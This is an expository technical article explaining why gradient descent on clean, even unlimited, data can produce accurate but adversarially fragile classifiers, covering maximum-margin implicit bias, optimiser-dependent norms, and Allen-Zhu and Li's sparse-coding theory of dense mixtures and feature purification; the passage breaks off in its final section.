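# Why gradient descent on clean data can produce non-robust classifiers even when the data are unlimited

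## The claim and the ideas behind it

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers have known for more than a decade that image-recognition neural networks are highly vulnerable to such changes. In an introductory article, Microsoft Research shows a picture of a panda that a network classifies as a papillon dog after a small perturbation.

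A network can fail like this and still be very accurate on ordinary images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines a standard network, WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labels 94.78% of the test photographs correctly, but this drops to 0% if an attacker may shift every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. Another network in the same comparison still labels 71.07% correctly under attack, so much more robust networks for this task exist.

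One explanation for non-robust classifiers is that gradient descent, the standard way of fitting a neural network, finds a fragile solution even though a robust one fits the same data. If so, collecting more ordinary data will not help. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proved a theorem of this kind for one family of artificial data.

### Terms

In a task with two classes, +1 and −1, an input x is a list of d numbers (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph), and the network turns it into a single score f(x). The sign of the score is the predicted label, and y is the correct label.

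The size of a perturbation δ depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Shifting all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7. For comparison, two images of pure random noise are typically about 23 apart in ℓ2.

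Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, give compact definitions of the two kinds of accuracy, with P standing for the probability over fresh inputs:

clean accuracy = P[ sign f(x) = y ]

robust accuracy at size ε = P[ sign f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The robust radius is the largest ε at which robust accuracy stays near 100%. Experimenters can't test every δ, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. As Salvatore and colleagues note, this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might break more inputs. The true value may therefore be lower than the 71.07% above, but the 0% is exact because accuracy can't go below zero.

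Most of the theorems concern a small network with one hidden layer, the two-layer ReLU network:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · ReLU(⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + bⱼ), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Each hidden neuron j multiplies the entries of the input by the matching entries of its weight vector wⱼ and adds the results, which is what the angle brackets denote. It outputs zero unless this sum exceeds a threshold set by the bias bⱼ. The sign of aⱼ determines which class the neuron counts towards.

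The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), is the usual measure of how badly a network does on one example, where f(x) is the network's score and y is the correct label, +1 or −1. A score of 0 gives a loss of 0.69, a score of 5 on the correct side gives 0.007, and a score of 5 on the wrong side gives just over 5. Gradient descent averages this loss over the training examples, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the average fastest, and repeats. With unlimited data, training minimises the population loss, which is the average over the whole data distribution. Clean training uses only the original examples. Adversarial training perturbs the examples so that the current network misclassifies them, trains the network on the perturbed examples, and then perturbs the examples again for the updated network.

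Many different settings of a large network's weights usually fit the training data equally well. A training algorithm's tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others is called its implicit bias, or inductive bias. Researchers began studying implicit bias because it seems to explain why very large networks work on new data. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, suggests that it may also make networks non-robust.

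### Three explanations of fragility

Early theories mostly attributed non-robustness to a shortage of data. When inputs have thousands of dimensions, a network can easily fit chance patterns in a finite sample, and an attacker can exploit this. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises a further finding by Schmidt and colleagues that learning a robust classifier can take significantly more examples than learning an accurate one. On this view, classifiers should become more robust as the amount of data grows.

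Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that classifiers can be non-robust because of the features in their data. A feature is a direction in input space that carries information about the label. On their account, some features predict the label on both training images and new ones, but a tiny perturbation can reverse them. Training for accuracy rewards the use of every predictive feature, including these fragile ones. More data would not change this, because the fragile features would still predict the label.

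The third explanation is the implicit bias of the training algorithm. The data permit a robust network, and gradient descent goes elsewhere.

The explanations overlap. Allen-Zhu and Li read their own theorem as support for Ilyas and colleagues, since it concerns networks that are accurate on fresh data but still fragile. The two accounts differ on whether the fragile part of the network improves clean accuracy. If it does, a robust network has to give up some accuracy. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data model, however, the fragile part adds almost nothing, so a robust network could do without it with almost no loss of accuracy, and its presence needs another explanation.

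### What the third explanation has to establish

The case against the training algorithm rests on three premises:

1. A robust network of the same kind also classifies all the clean data correctly.
2. Clean training on unlimited data arrives at a different network, and that one is fragile.
3. The cause is how training chooses among networks, whichever samples it happens to receive.

Whether a robust network exists depends first on the data. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, point out that if examples with opposite labels lie close together, no robust solution exists, so the failure is not due to the optimiser. Theorists therefore study well-separated data, for which they can construct a robust network. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, construct one by giving every training example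 its own hidden neuron, with a threshold so high that the neuron outputs zero on all the other examples.

The cause of a classifier's fragility also depends on the family of networks being trained. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, a linear classifier (one that only adds up weighted inputs) can be perfectly accurate when the inputs carry no noise, but no linear classifier is robust. Fragility in that case comes from the restriction to linear classifiers.

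Nobody has written down such a network for photographs. The main reason to believe one exists is that these perturbations do not fool human vision. The robust networks trained so far are less reassuring. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a ResNet-34 network on clean CIFAR-10 images, it reached clean accuracy above 80% but robust accuracy of 0%. After adversarial training, robust accuracy was above 42%, but they report clean accuracy only as above 65%. That loss of clean accuracy may be a defect of present methods or an unavoidable consequence of robustness, and the experiment does not settle which. The first premise is therefore proved for some artificial data but is still a conjecture for images.

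High-dimensional geometry could undercut the premise that a robust classifier exists. If inputs spread evenly over a sphere, a ball or a cube, any division of the space into a few sizeable classes leaves most points near a boundary, whatever algorithm produced it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) judges that this geometry alone probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice. Real data may lie closer to a structured surface than to a uniform sphere.

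The same work also describes learning problems in which a robust classifier exists and enough samples would identify it, but no statistical-query algorithm can find it efficiently. Statistical-query algorithms are a broad class that learn about the data only through averages. Fragility in these problems would reflect the difficulty of the problem more than any peculiarity of gradient descent. That does not explain the fragility in Allen-Zhu and Li's setting, where adversarial training finds a robust network efficiently.

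Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, for their data, one perturbation direction fools networks that started from different random weights. If the cause were the particular samples or the random starting weights, independently trained networks should instead have unrelated weaknesses. They name two causes, gradient descent and the structure of the inputs, and call both necessary "in some sense". Gradient descent alone is not sufficient, because they mention simple data sets on which clean training reaches the best possible robust accuracy.

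Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, give a small example of a favourable bias, with a network of two neurons and a dataset of two points. Once the network classifies both points correctly, gradient descent converges to the most robust solution, with the boundary exactly halfway between the points, but it does so very slowly. For almost every starting point, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t after t steps, so each halving of the gap requires squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion.

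### Why unlimited data may leave the choice open

Even unlimited clean data can leave the position of a classifier's boundary undetermined. Suppose inputs occur only at x = −1, with label −1, and at x = +1, with label +1. Any boundary s between them gives 100% clean accuracy. With s = 0, an attacker has to move an input by a full unit to flip its classification, but with s = 0.99, a shift of just over 0.01 is enough to flip the positive point. A million more samples would only repeat the same two points, so they would provide no information about where between them s should go.

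Photographs vary far more than two points do, but they still leave most of the input space empty. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images in one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 to 20 effective dimensions, out of 3,072. The standard network confidently assigns each class a set of inputs that spans about 3,060 dimensions. Clean data determine the right answer on the thin set where photographs occur. A perturbed photograph generally lies outside that set, so the population loss does not include it.

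"Occur" is slightly loose here, because many theoretical models add Gaussian noise to the inputs, which gives every point in the space some chance of appearing. The chance can be so small at some points that mistakes there hardly affect the average loss, so training to minimize that average does little to correct them.

The absence of label noise also matters. If an input had the label +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, the population logistic loss would have a single best score at that input, ln(p/(1 − p)), and unlimited data would determine the score as well as its sign. With noiseless labels, only the sign has to be right, and many networks get the sign right on every input.

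### Equal error is not equal loss

Networks that make no mistakes can still have different losses, because the loss depends on the size of the score. Give the two-point classifier the score f(x) = a(x − s), where a is its steepness:

| Boundary s | Steepness a | Classification error | Logistic loss | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1 |

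The fragile classifier in the middle row has a much lower loss than the robust one above it only because it is steeper. At equal steepness, the robust classifier has the lower loss. Richer networks don't guarantee the robust classifier this advantage. Vardi and colleagues show that the quantity gradient descent tends to favour in two-layer networks can conflict with robustness.

The loss cannot be zero in any row. As Vardi explains for linear classifiers, the loss is positive for all finite weights and tends to zero only as the weights grow without limit, so it has no minimiser. The weights can grow this way along any direction that separates the classes, and there may be infinitely many such directions. Implicit bias concerns the direction in which the weights grow.

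The argument centres on Allen-Zhu and Li's assertion that in their setting a robust network is also a global minimiser of the clean training objective. However, their theorems on clean and adversarial training bound classification error, which is a weaker result. Their objective also includes a penalty on large weights, so two networks with equally few errors will generally have different objective values. If the non-robust network has the lower value, the objective explains the outcome, and any competent optimiser would have reached the same result. The choice of network is due to the algorithm only if the two values are equal or nearly equal.

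In at least one proven case, a tiny loss does not determine whether a network is robust. Li and colleagues consider inputs that fall into clusters and label each training example with its cluster. They construct a fragile network with nearly perfect clean accuracy and a loss that is exponentially small in the dimension. Gradient descent on the same problem reaches a robust network instead, so the implicit bias favors robustness in this case.

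### Three senses of "unlimited"

In the strictest sense, unlimited data means that every training step uses the exact gradient of the population loss. The dimension d can stay fixed, and because the calculation uses no samples, sampling error cannot explain why the classifier is non-robust.

Allen-Zhu and Li use a large finite sample. Their theorem requires at least some fixed power of d training examples and sets no upper limit, so they can say that fragility persists with infinitely many. "Near-perfect" and "near-zero" accuracy still describe the case where d is large.

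In a weaker sense of "unlimited", the number of examples grows only together with the dimension d. For k clusters, the theorem on averaged features by Li and colleagues requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰ and the number of examples to lie between order k⁷ and exp(O(log² d)). That upper limit grows faster than any fixed power of d, but at a fixed dimension the theorem does not cover a sample that grows forever. This matters because the clusters have Gaussian noise. With enough draws at fixed d, a positive example will eventually fall among the negative ones, and the labels are then no longer noiseless in the sense the argument requires.

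The main theorem of Vardi and colleagues shows that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, fails to find a robust network even though one exists. The theorem does not cover unlimited data in any of the senses above. It applies only when there are at most about a third as many training examples as dimensions, and it concerns perturbations of the training points themselves. For larger samples their evidence is experimental: the same small perturbation changed the network's labels for almost all the examples, even when the examples far outnumbered the dimensions.

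## Linear classifiers: the bias worked out exactly

For linear classifiers, the solution that gradient descent finds is known exactly. A linear classifier gives an input x the score f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, with one weight per input coordinate. The training data are linearly separable if some weight vector w puts every example on the correct side of the boundary.

### The maximum-margin theorem

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps of gradient descent on the logistic loss, the weights have the form

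w(t) = ŵ · ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector, in ℓ2 norm, that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The first term grows without limit, so the direction of w(t) approaches that of ŵ. This happens from any starting point and at any step size below a threshold that depends on the data. The gap between the two directions shrinks only like 1/ln t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. After a million steps, the loss is on the order of 1/1,000,000, but the error in direction is still on the order of 1/14.

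The logistic loss has this effect because of its exponential tail. An example with a large score s on the correct side contributes to the gradient with a strength of about e^(−s), so one with a score of 20 contributes about 22,000 times less than one with a score of 10. As the weights grow, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors. The weight vector ends up as a sum of support vectors with positive coefficients (counting each negative example with its sign reversed), which is exactly the form of the solution to the shortest-vector problem.

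To see what this means for robustness, consider an attacker who adds δ to an input. The score changes by ⟨w, δ⟩, which is at most ‖w‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂, and it changes by that much when δ points straight along w. Reaching the boundary therefore takes a perturbation of ℓ2 norm y·f(x)/‖w‖₂. This distance, taken for the training example nearest the boundary, is the ℓ2 margin. Keeping every score at 1 or more with the shortest possible w makes the margin as large as it can be. So among all linear classifiers, gradient descent approaches the one with the largest ℓ2 robust radius on the training points. (The result is for classifiers without a constant term. Soudry and colleagues note that if one adds a constant coordinate to the inputs, the solution is no longer quite the maximum-margin one in the original space.)

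An ℓ∞ attacker can instead move every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, the ℓ1 norm, so the ℓ∞ robust radius is y·f(x)/‖w‖₁. Nothing in gradient descent minimizes the ℓ1 norm. With d coordinates, it can be up to √d times the ℓ2 norm, and it reaches that maximum when all the weights have the same magnitude.

### An example with 101 coordinates

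Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, the first coordinate of the input equals y, and each of the other 100 coordinates equals 0.1y. The input is then always either v = (1, 0.1, ..., 0.1) or −v.

Gradient descent starts from zero with a step size of 1. Both points then have a score of 0, where the logistic loss has a slope of −1/2, so the first step gives the weights (0.5, 0.05, ..., 0.05). Because y·x equals v for both points, every later step adds a smaller multiple of v, and the weights keep the direction (1, 0.1, ..., 0.1) from the first step onwards.

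With these weights the score of v is 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2, and the ℓ1 norm of the weights is 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size 2/11, about 0.18, can therefore bring the score to zero, and a larger one in the same direction flips the label. The perturbation lowers the first coordinate only from 1 to 0.82, but changes each weak coordinate from 0.1 to −0.08. The weights (1, 0, ..., 0) also classify both points correctly, and they withstand every ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1.

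More data cannot help here, because gradient descent produces the same sequence of weights whether it uses one training example, a million, or the exact population loss.

The gap can be much wider. With 10,000 weak coordinates of size 0.01, gradient descent learns a classifier with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/101, or about 0.02, while a classifier that uses only the first coordinate still has a radius of 1.

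If training starts at a robust solution with weights (5, 0, ..., 0), clean gradient descent with a step size of 1 moves away from it. After about 11,000 steps, the weights are close to (7.5, 0.25, ..., 0.25) and the ℓ∞ radius has fallen from 1 to 0.31. The limit is again 0.18 because, under the theorem, it does not depend on the starting point. But getting down to even 0.2 would take more than 10¹⁹ steps, so a real training run can stop very far from the limit.

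The weak coordinates are fragile features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, but they do not improve clean accuracy, which is already 100% without them. They do raise the score for a given length of w by a factor of √2.

### The optimiser decides which norm

*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) generalised this picture by combining an older result on robust linear classifiers with a theorem about steepest descent, a family of methods that includes gradient descent. Each method in the family takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its size, measured in a particular norm. On separable data, the method converges to the classifier with the largest margin when the weights are measured in that norm. This classifier is as robust as possible to perturbations measured in the dual norm, which is the most a perturbation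 can change the score when the weights have norm 1. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

Sign gradient descent moves every weight by the same amount, up or down, and this corresponds to measuring updates in ℓ∞. It is therefore robust against ℓ1 perturbations, where the attacker has a fixed total change to distribute over the coordinates. Coordinate descent moves only the weight with the largest gradient, corresponds to ℓ1, and is robust against ℓ∞ perturbations. In the 101-coordinate example, starting from zero, the three methods give these results:

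| Optimiser | Direction of the weights | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign gradient descent | (1, 1, ..., 1) | 11 | 1.09 | 0.11 |
| Gradient descent | (1, 0.1, ..., 0.1) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0, ..., 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each method is best in one column, and all three have perfect clean accuracy. In experiments on synthetic separable data, Faghri and colleagues found the same pairing of optimisers with attacks, and the differences grew with the ratio of dimensions to examples.

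The way the weights enter the function, called the parametrisation, also matters. A two-layer convolutional network without ReLUs still computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can represent the same linear classifiers. But gradient descent now acts on the weights of the two layers, and under some conditions on convergence it favours combined weights whose Fourier coefficients (their components at each frequency) have the smallest ℓ1 norm. This makes the network as robust as possible to perturbations with a cap on the size of every frequency component. It does not help against ordinary ℓ∞ attacks in the 101-coordinate example, where this rule selects equal weights on all coordinates and the ℓ∞ radius drops to 0.11. In a fully connected linear network, gradient descent still favours the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin.

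A penalty on large weights can determine which classifier is learned, as the optimiser does when there is no penalty. Faghri and colleagues show that as the strength of a penalty on some norm of the weights goes to zero, the best solution approaches the maximum-margin classifier for that norm. A tiny ℓ2 penalty therefore makes the fragile weights in the example the optimum of the training objective, so their fragility is better attributed to the objective than to gradient descent. A tiny ℓ1 penalty would make (1, 0, ..., 0) the optimum instead.

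### Adversarial training of the same models

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation has an exact formula, so adversarial training can be analyzed in the same way. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) studies gradient descent on examples with the worst perturbation up to a size c, where c is small enough that the perturbed data remain separable.

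With ℓ2 perturbations, adversarial training converges to the same classifier as clean training, as one would expect, since clean training already converges to the most robust one. But adversarial training can converge much faster. With a suitable c, its error in direction after T steps falls roughly like 1/√T, compared with 1/log T for clean training. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, reaching an error of 0.05 takes about 400 steps with adversarial training and almost 500 million with clean training.

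Adversarial training with ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to c finds the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin when every training point is replaced by the cube of all its permitted perturbations. In the 101-coordinate example, the weights are found by subtracting c from every entry of v, stopping at zero. Training with c = 0.05 gives (0.95, 0.05, ..., 0.05) and raises the ℓ∞ radius from 0.18 to 0.24. Any c from 0.1 up to just below 1 gives weights proportional to (1, 0, ..., 0) and a radius of 1, because a perturbation of 0.1 can erase a weak coordinate, so the weak coordinates no longer predict anything on the perturbed examples. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) extends this analysis from gradient descent to steepest descent in other norms.

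### Step size, Adam and other recent results

The bias of gradient descent on linear models does not seem to depend on small steps, which matters because practitioners often use steps far larger than the early theorems allow. Wu and Braverman (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that clean training approaches the ℓ2 maximum-margin direction at any constant step size, even when the loss goes up and down. With the exponential loss instead of the logistic loss, large steps can make training diverge. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, proved the corresponding result for ℓ∞ adversarial training, where the earlier proof needed steps exponentially small in the square root of the dimension. The clean and adversarial solutions therefore stay different however large the step. With large steps, however, for any number of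 iterations there is a dataset on which the adversarial loss is still not close to its minimum.

Adam, the standard optimiser for large neural networks, rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so it resembles sign gradient descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that it converges to the maximum "ℓ∞-margin". Here ℓ∞ refers to the norm of the weights, so the classifier is as robust as possible against ℓ1 perturbations rather than ℓ∞ ones. In the 101-coordinate example, Adam initialised at zero would learn equal weights and have an ℓ∞ radius of 0.11, which is smaller than plain gradient descent's.

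That proof leaves out the small constant ϵ that Adam's update includes to avoid division by zero, and with ϵ included the limit is the ℓ2 margin again. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) reconciled the two results by working out the timing. With steps that shrink like 1/√t, Adam's updates start to resemble those of gradient descent after on the order of (ln 1/ϵ)² steps, which is a few hundred for the usual ϵ of 10⁻⁸. By then the weights are already large and point close to the sign-descent solution. Turning them towards the ℓ2 solution takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ϵ, so a training run could easily end first.

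Batch size also affects Adam's bias. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam reaches the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier when it processes one example at a time, although full-batch Adam is biased toward the ℓ∞ margin. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) prove that for linear networks with three or more layers and a constant learning rate, no norm of the weights describes Adam's bias, and the final direction can depend on the starting weights. So, unlike with gradient descent, there is no general rule for which perturbations an Adam-trained classifier will resist.

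### What a linear model leaves out

On separable data, the bias of gradient descent cannot explain why a linear classifier is fragile in ℓ2. Gradient descent approaches the linear classifier with the largest ℓ2 radius on the training points, so if its solution is fragile in ℓ2, every other linear classifier is at least as fragile. The cause would then be the data or the restriction to linear functions. The theorem does not apply when the classes overlap, as Gaussian classes do.

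This is a serious gap, because the 8/255 perturbations that fool CIFAR-10 networks are also small in ℓ2. In the 101-coordinate example, by contrast, the ℓ∞ perturbation of 2/11 has an ℓ2 norm of 1.83, nearly two thirds of the distance between the two points. The linear theory only accounts for fragility of this second kind, where a perturbation changes each coordinate slightly but moves the input far overall. A related margin theorem holds for ReLU networks, but it measures the margin relative to the size of the network's weights, and that margin no longer corresponds to a distance between inputs and the boundary.

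Linear models also learn no hidden features. In the example, the fragile directions are given as coordinates of the input, and gradient descent only decides how much weight each one gets. A network with a hidden layer has to learn its own directions, and one neuron can mix a robust direction with many non-robust ones. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute fragility to this mixing, which cannot occur in a model without hidden neurons.

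## Sparse inputs: a proof that holds with infinitely many examples

Allen-Zhu and Li analyze this mixing in a two-layer ReLU network where each input combines a few directions from a large fixed set. Their proof covers the whole of training, starting from random weights. It applies to perturbations that are small in ℓ2 norm, which the linear theory does not explain.

### The data model

An input in the sparse coding model has the form

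x = Mz + ξ

The columns M₁, ..., M_d of the matrix M form the dictionary. They are directions in input space, each of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. The hidden vector z gives the amount of each direction in the input, and ξ is noise. Researchers have long used models of this kind for images, text and speech. For images, the dictionary might contain short edges at different positions, and z would be non-zero only for the few edges that appear in the image.

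The entries of z are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Each entry is either zero or between 1/√k and 1 in size. In a typical input, about k of the d entries are active (non-zero), many of them close to 1/√k in size, so the signal Mz has length about 1. The theory requires k to be at most d^0.499, just under √d.

The label is y = sign ⟨w⋆, z⟩, with no labeling errors. Every entry of w⋆ has size about 1, so all directions matter about equally. The sum ⟨w⋆, z⟩ has about k terms with random signs, and its typical size is 1.

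The noise vector can be longer than the signal by any constant factor, but Gaussian noise spreads over all d directions, so its component in each is only about 1/√d. The model also allows noise spikes in individual dictionary directions, up to 1/k^0.501, which is just below the smallest active entry.

If d = 10,000, k = d^0.36 (about 28), and all unspecified constants are 1, the smallest active entry is 0.19 and the Gaussian noise in each direction is about 0.01. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the theorems require d to be sufficiently large.

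### A robust network for these inputs

The accurate but fragile linear classifier for this data has weights Mw⋆ and gives a noiseless input the score ⟨w⋆, z⟩. The vector Mw⋆ has length about √d, so a perturbation of length τ in the opposite direction lowers the score by τ√d. A length of about 1/√d, or 0.01, is therefore enough to flip the label. This perturbation changes each of the 10,000 dictionary coordinates by only 0.0001, but the changes add up. No linear classifier is robust to perturbations of about this size. If the noise has the same length as the signal, linear classifiers and constant-degree polynomials don't reach useful accuracy even on clean data.

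A threshold solves both problems. Consider the classifier

f(x) = Σⱼ w⋆ⱼ · ⟨Mⱼ, x⟩, counting only those j with |⟨Mⱼ, x⟩| ≥ 1/(2√k)

In the example, the threshold is 0.09. Active entries of 0.19 or more pass it and noise of 0.01 does not, so the score has about 28 terms instead of 10,000. An attacker gains little from the inactive directions, because pushing one of them over the threshold takes a perturbation of length 0.09 and adds only about 0.09 to the score. The attacker does better by perturbing the k ≈ 28 active directions, where a perturbation of length τ can change the score by τ√k. Flipping the label this way takes a perturbation of length about 1/√k, or 0.19.

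Allen-Zhu and Li state that this radius is the best possible, up to constants. A perturbation of length 1/√k can change ⟨w⋆, z⟩, the sum that defines the label, by about 1, which is enough to flip its sign.

A pair of ReLUs for each direction can approximate the thresholded terms. So for this data, there is a two-layer network that is accurate and about as robust as any classifier could be.

### The network and the training procedure

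The network in the proof has slightly more than d hidden neurons, and its score is

f(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − b) − ReLU(−⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − b)]

Neuron i fires when the absolute value of ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ exceeds b, and outputs zero otherwise. Allen-Zhu and Li also add a little Gaussian noise inside each ReLU, mainly to smooth its kink and simplify the proof. They fix the output weights at 1, so gradient descent changes only the hidden weight vectors wᵢ.

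The training objective is the average logistic loss plus a penalty on each neuron:

λ · (‖wᵢ‖²/2 + ‖wᵢ‖³/3), with λ slightly above 1/d

The squared term is ordinary weight decay. The cubic term imitates weight decay combined with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network. The penalty is meant to rule out overfitting as a cause of fragility.

The weights start at tiny random values. The threshold b also starts small. It is raised by hand, by the same amount at every step, until it reaches about 1/√k, and is then held constant.

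Once the number of training examples reaches a certain power of d, the sample gradient differs from the gradient of the population loss by at most an inverse power of d, simultaneously for all weights of moderate size. The rest of the proof can therefore follow the population gradient, and additional examples only bring the sample gradient closer to it.

### How a neuron locks on to one direction

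At the start, every neuron has a small accidental overlap with every dictionary direction. With slightly more than d neurons, each direction Mⱼ has at least one neuron that overlaps with it a little more than usual and has no comparable overlap with any other direction. The authors call this winning a lottery ticket. In their proof sketch, the winning neuron's squared overlap is only about 1% above the usual maximum.

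The threshold turns this small advantage into a large one. When zⱼ is at its full size, the winning neuron's input passes the threshold, and without zⱼ it rarely does. Whether the neuron fires depends mainly on zⱼ, which is correlated with the label, so the gradient consistently pushes the neuron towards Mⱼ. The pushes in other directions mostly cancel out. The network's accuracy is still around 50% at this stage, but many neurons already each point mainly along a single dictionary direction, and they keep that direction for the rest of training.

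### How the dense mixture builds up

As the loss starts to fall, each of these neurons also picks up a little of every other direction. Leaving out the noise, gradient descent moves neuron i along

E[ y · ℓ′ · 1(neuron i fires) · Mz ]

where E is the average over the data and ℓ′ = 1/(1 + e^(y·f(x))) is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger for inputs on which the network does worse. To find how far this step goes along Mw⋆, take the inner product of the two. The columns of M are at right angles and have length 1, so ⟨Mz, Mw⋆⟩ = ⟨z, w⋆⟩, and the result is

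E[ ℓ′ · 1(neuron i fires) · y⟨w⋆, z⟩ ] = E[ ℓ′ · 1(neuron i fires) · |⟨w⋆, z⟩| ]

The second form holds because y is the sign of ⟨w⋆, z⟩. None of the three factors can be negative. Every input that makes the neuron fire therefore pushes it towards Mw⋆ and none pushes it away, so averaging over more data cannot remove the effect. The dictionary directions are orthogonal, so correlations between them can't be the cause either.

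A rough count gives the size of the effect. The label is about equally correlated with every entry of z. A neuron that has locked on to Mⱼ fires whenever zⱼ is active, so it picks up the whole correlation between zⱼ and the label. But it fires on only a fraction k/d of all inputs, so it picks up only that fraction of the correlation between the label and any other entry. The other components therefore grow k/d times as fast as the main one. Up to an overall scale, the neuron ends up as

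wᵢ ≈ w⋆ⱼMⱼ + (k/d) · Mw⋆

Allen-Zhu and Li call the second term a dense mixture because it contains a small amount of nearly every dictionary direction. In the example, each amount is 0.0028, and the roughly 10,000 small components together have a length of 0.28, compared with 1 for the main component.

The weight penalty limits this growth by shrinking the weights at a rate of about 1/d per unit of training time. The loss gradient adds about k/d along Mw⋆, so the two balance when ⟨wᵢ, Mw⋆⟩ is about k, which is the value for a mixture of this size.

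### Why clean inputs hardly reveal it

A clean input contains only about 28 of the 10,000 directions, with random signs, so it is almost perpendicular to Mw⋆, and the cosine of the angle between them is about 1/√d, or 0.01. For a typical input, the mixture changes what a neuron receives by about 0.003, while the neuron's own direction contributes at least 0.19 when the input contains it.

According to Microsoft Research's summary, the mixture correlates strongly with the average of the inputs but only weakly with any particular input. Each input must be multiplied by its label before averaging, because z is symmetric and the plain average of the inputs is therefore zero. The average of y·x points roughly along Mw⋆.

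A perturbation along −y·Mw⋆ lines up with the mixture exactly. With a length of 0.13 it affects the mixture about 13 times as much as the entire clean input does, although the input is nearly eight times as long. It also shifts every firing neuron in the same harmful direction. For an input with |⟨w⋆, z⟩| = 1, leaving out the thresholds, the contributions to the score on the correct side are:

| | From the main components | From the dense mixtures |
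|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 1 | 0.08 |
| Perturbation of length 0.13 along −y·Mw⋆ | −0.04 | −1.0 |

The perturbation almost cancels the score, and a slightly longer one reverses it. The same calculation gives the general formula for the required length. About k neurons fire, and a perturbation of length τ shifts each of them by τk/√d through its mixture. The total shift is τk²/√d, which reaches 1 at τ = √d/k². Gaussian noise of length 1 would typically change the score by only about 0.1, because it has no preferred direction.

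The attack uses only the data's dictionary, w⋆, and the input's label, so the attacker needs no access to the network. The same direction therefore fools networks trained from different random initial weights.

### The three theorems

Allen-Zhu and Li state their three main results for k = d^0.36. Each holds with high probability over the random starting weights and the sample.

By Theorem 5.1, after about d^1.01/η steps of clean training, where η is the step size, the clean error tends to zero as d grows. But if every input moves by a distance τ along −y·Mw⋆, the error tends to 100%, for any τ from slightly below 1/√k upwards. Longer training doesn't help, since the result holds for up to d^(log d)/η steps, which is more than any fixed power of d.

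Theorem 5.2 shows that after clean training, each neuron has large components in at most a constant number of directions, and the random starting weights determine which. A number of neurons proportional to d have only one such direction. The remaining components, measured in the direction of Mw⋆, average k/d up to a factor of d^c, where c is at most 0.001.

Theorem 5.3 covers adversarial training that starts from the clean-trained network and uses perturbations of length up to slightly below 1/√k. After roughly k²/η further steps, the network withstands nearly all the perturbations that the training attack produces. If that attack is the fast gradient method, which takes a single step along the gradient of the score with respect to the input, the network withstands every perturbation up to that length on nearly all inputs, including ones that a better attack would find. The total squared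 change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of their total squared size, so adversarial training keeps the main components and mostly removes the mixtures. The paper calls this feature purification and reports signs of it in networks trained on CIFAR-10.

The gradient formula also explains why training on perturbed examples removes the mixture. If the attack moves an input by τ along −y·Mw⋆, the factor |⟨w⋆, z⟩| becomes |⟨w⋆, z⟩| − τ√d. In the example with τ = 0.13, this is about 1 − 13 = −12. The step along Mw⋆ therefore reverses direction and becomes much larger, so training on perturbed examples removes the mixture faster than clean training added it.

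### The range of sparsity in which the gap exists

Clean training is at fault only if the attack is shorter than the best possible robust radius. This requires √d/k² < 1/√k, which is the same as k > d^(1/3). At the upper end, the result requires k to stay below about √d, where the mixture would become as long as the main component. With 10,000 dimensions, the scales are:

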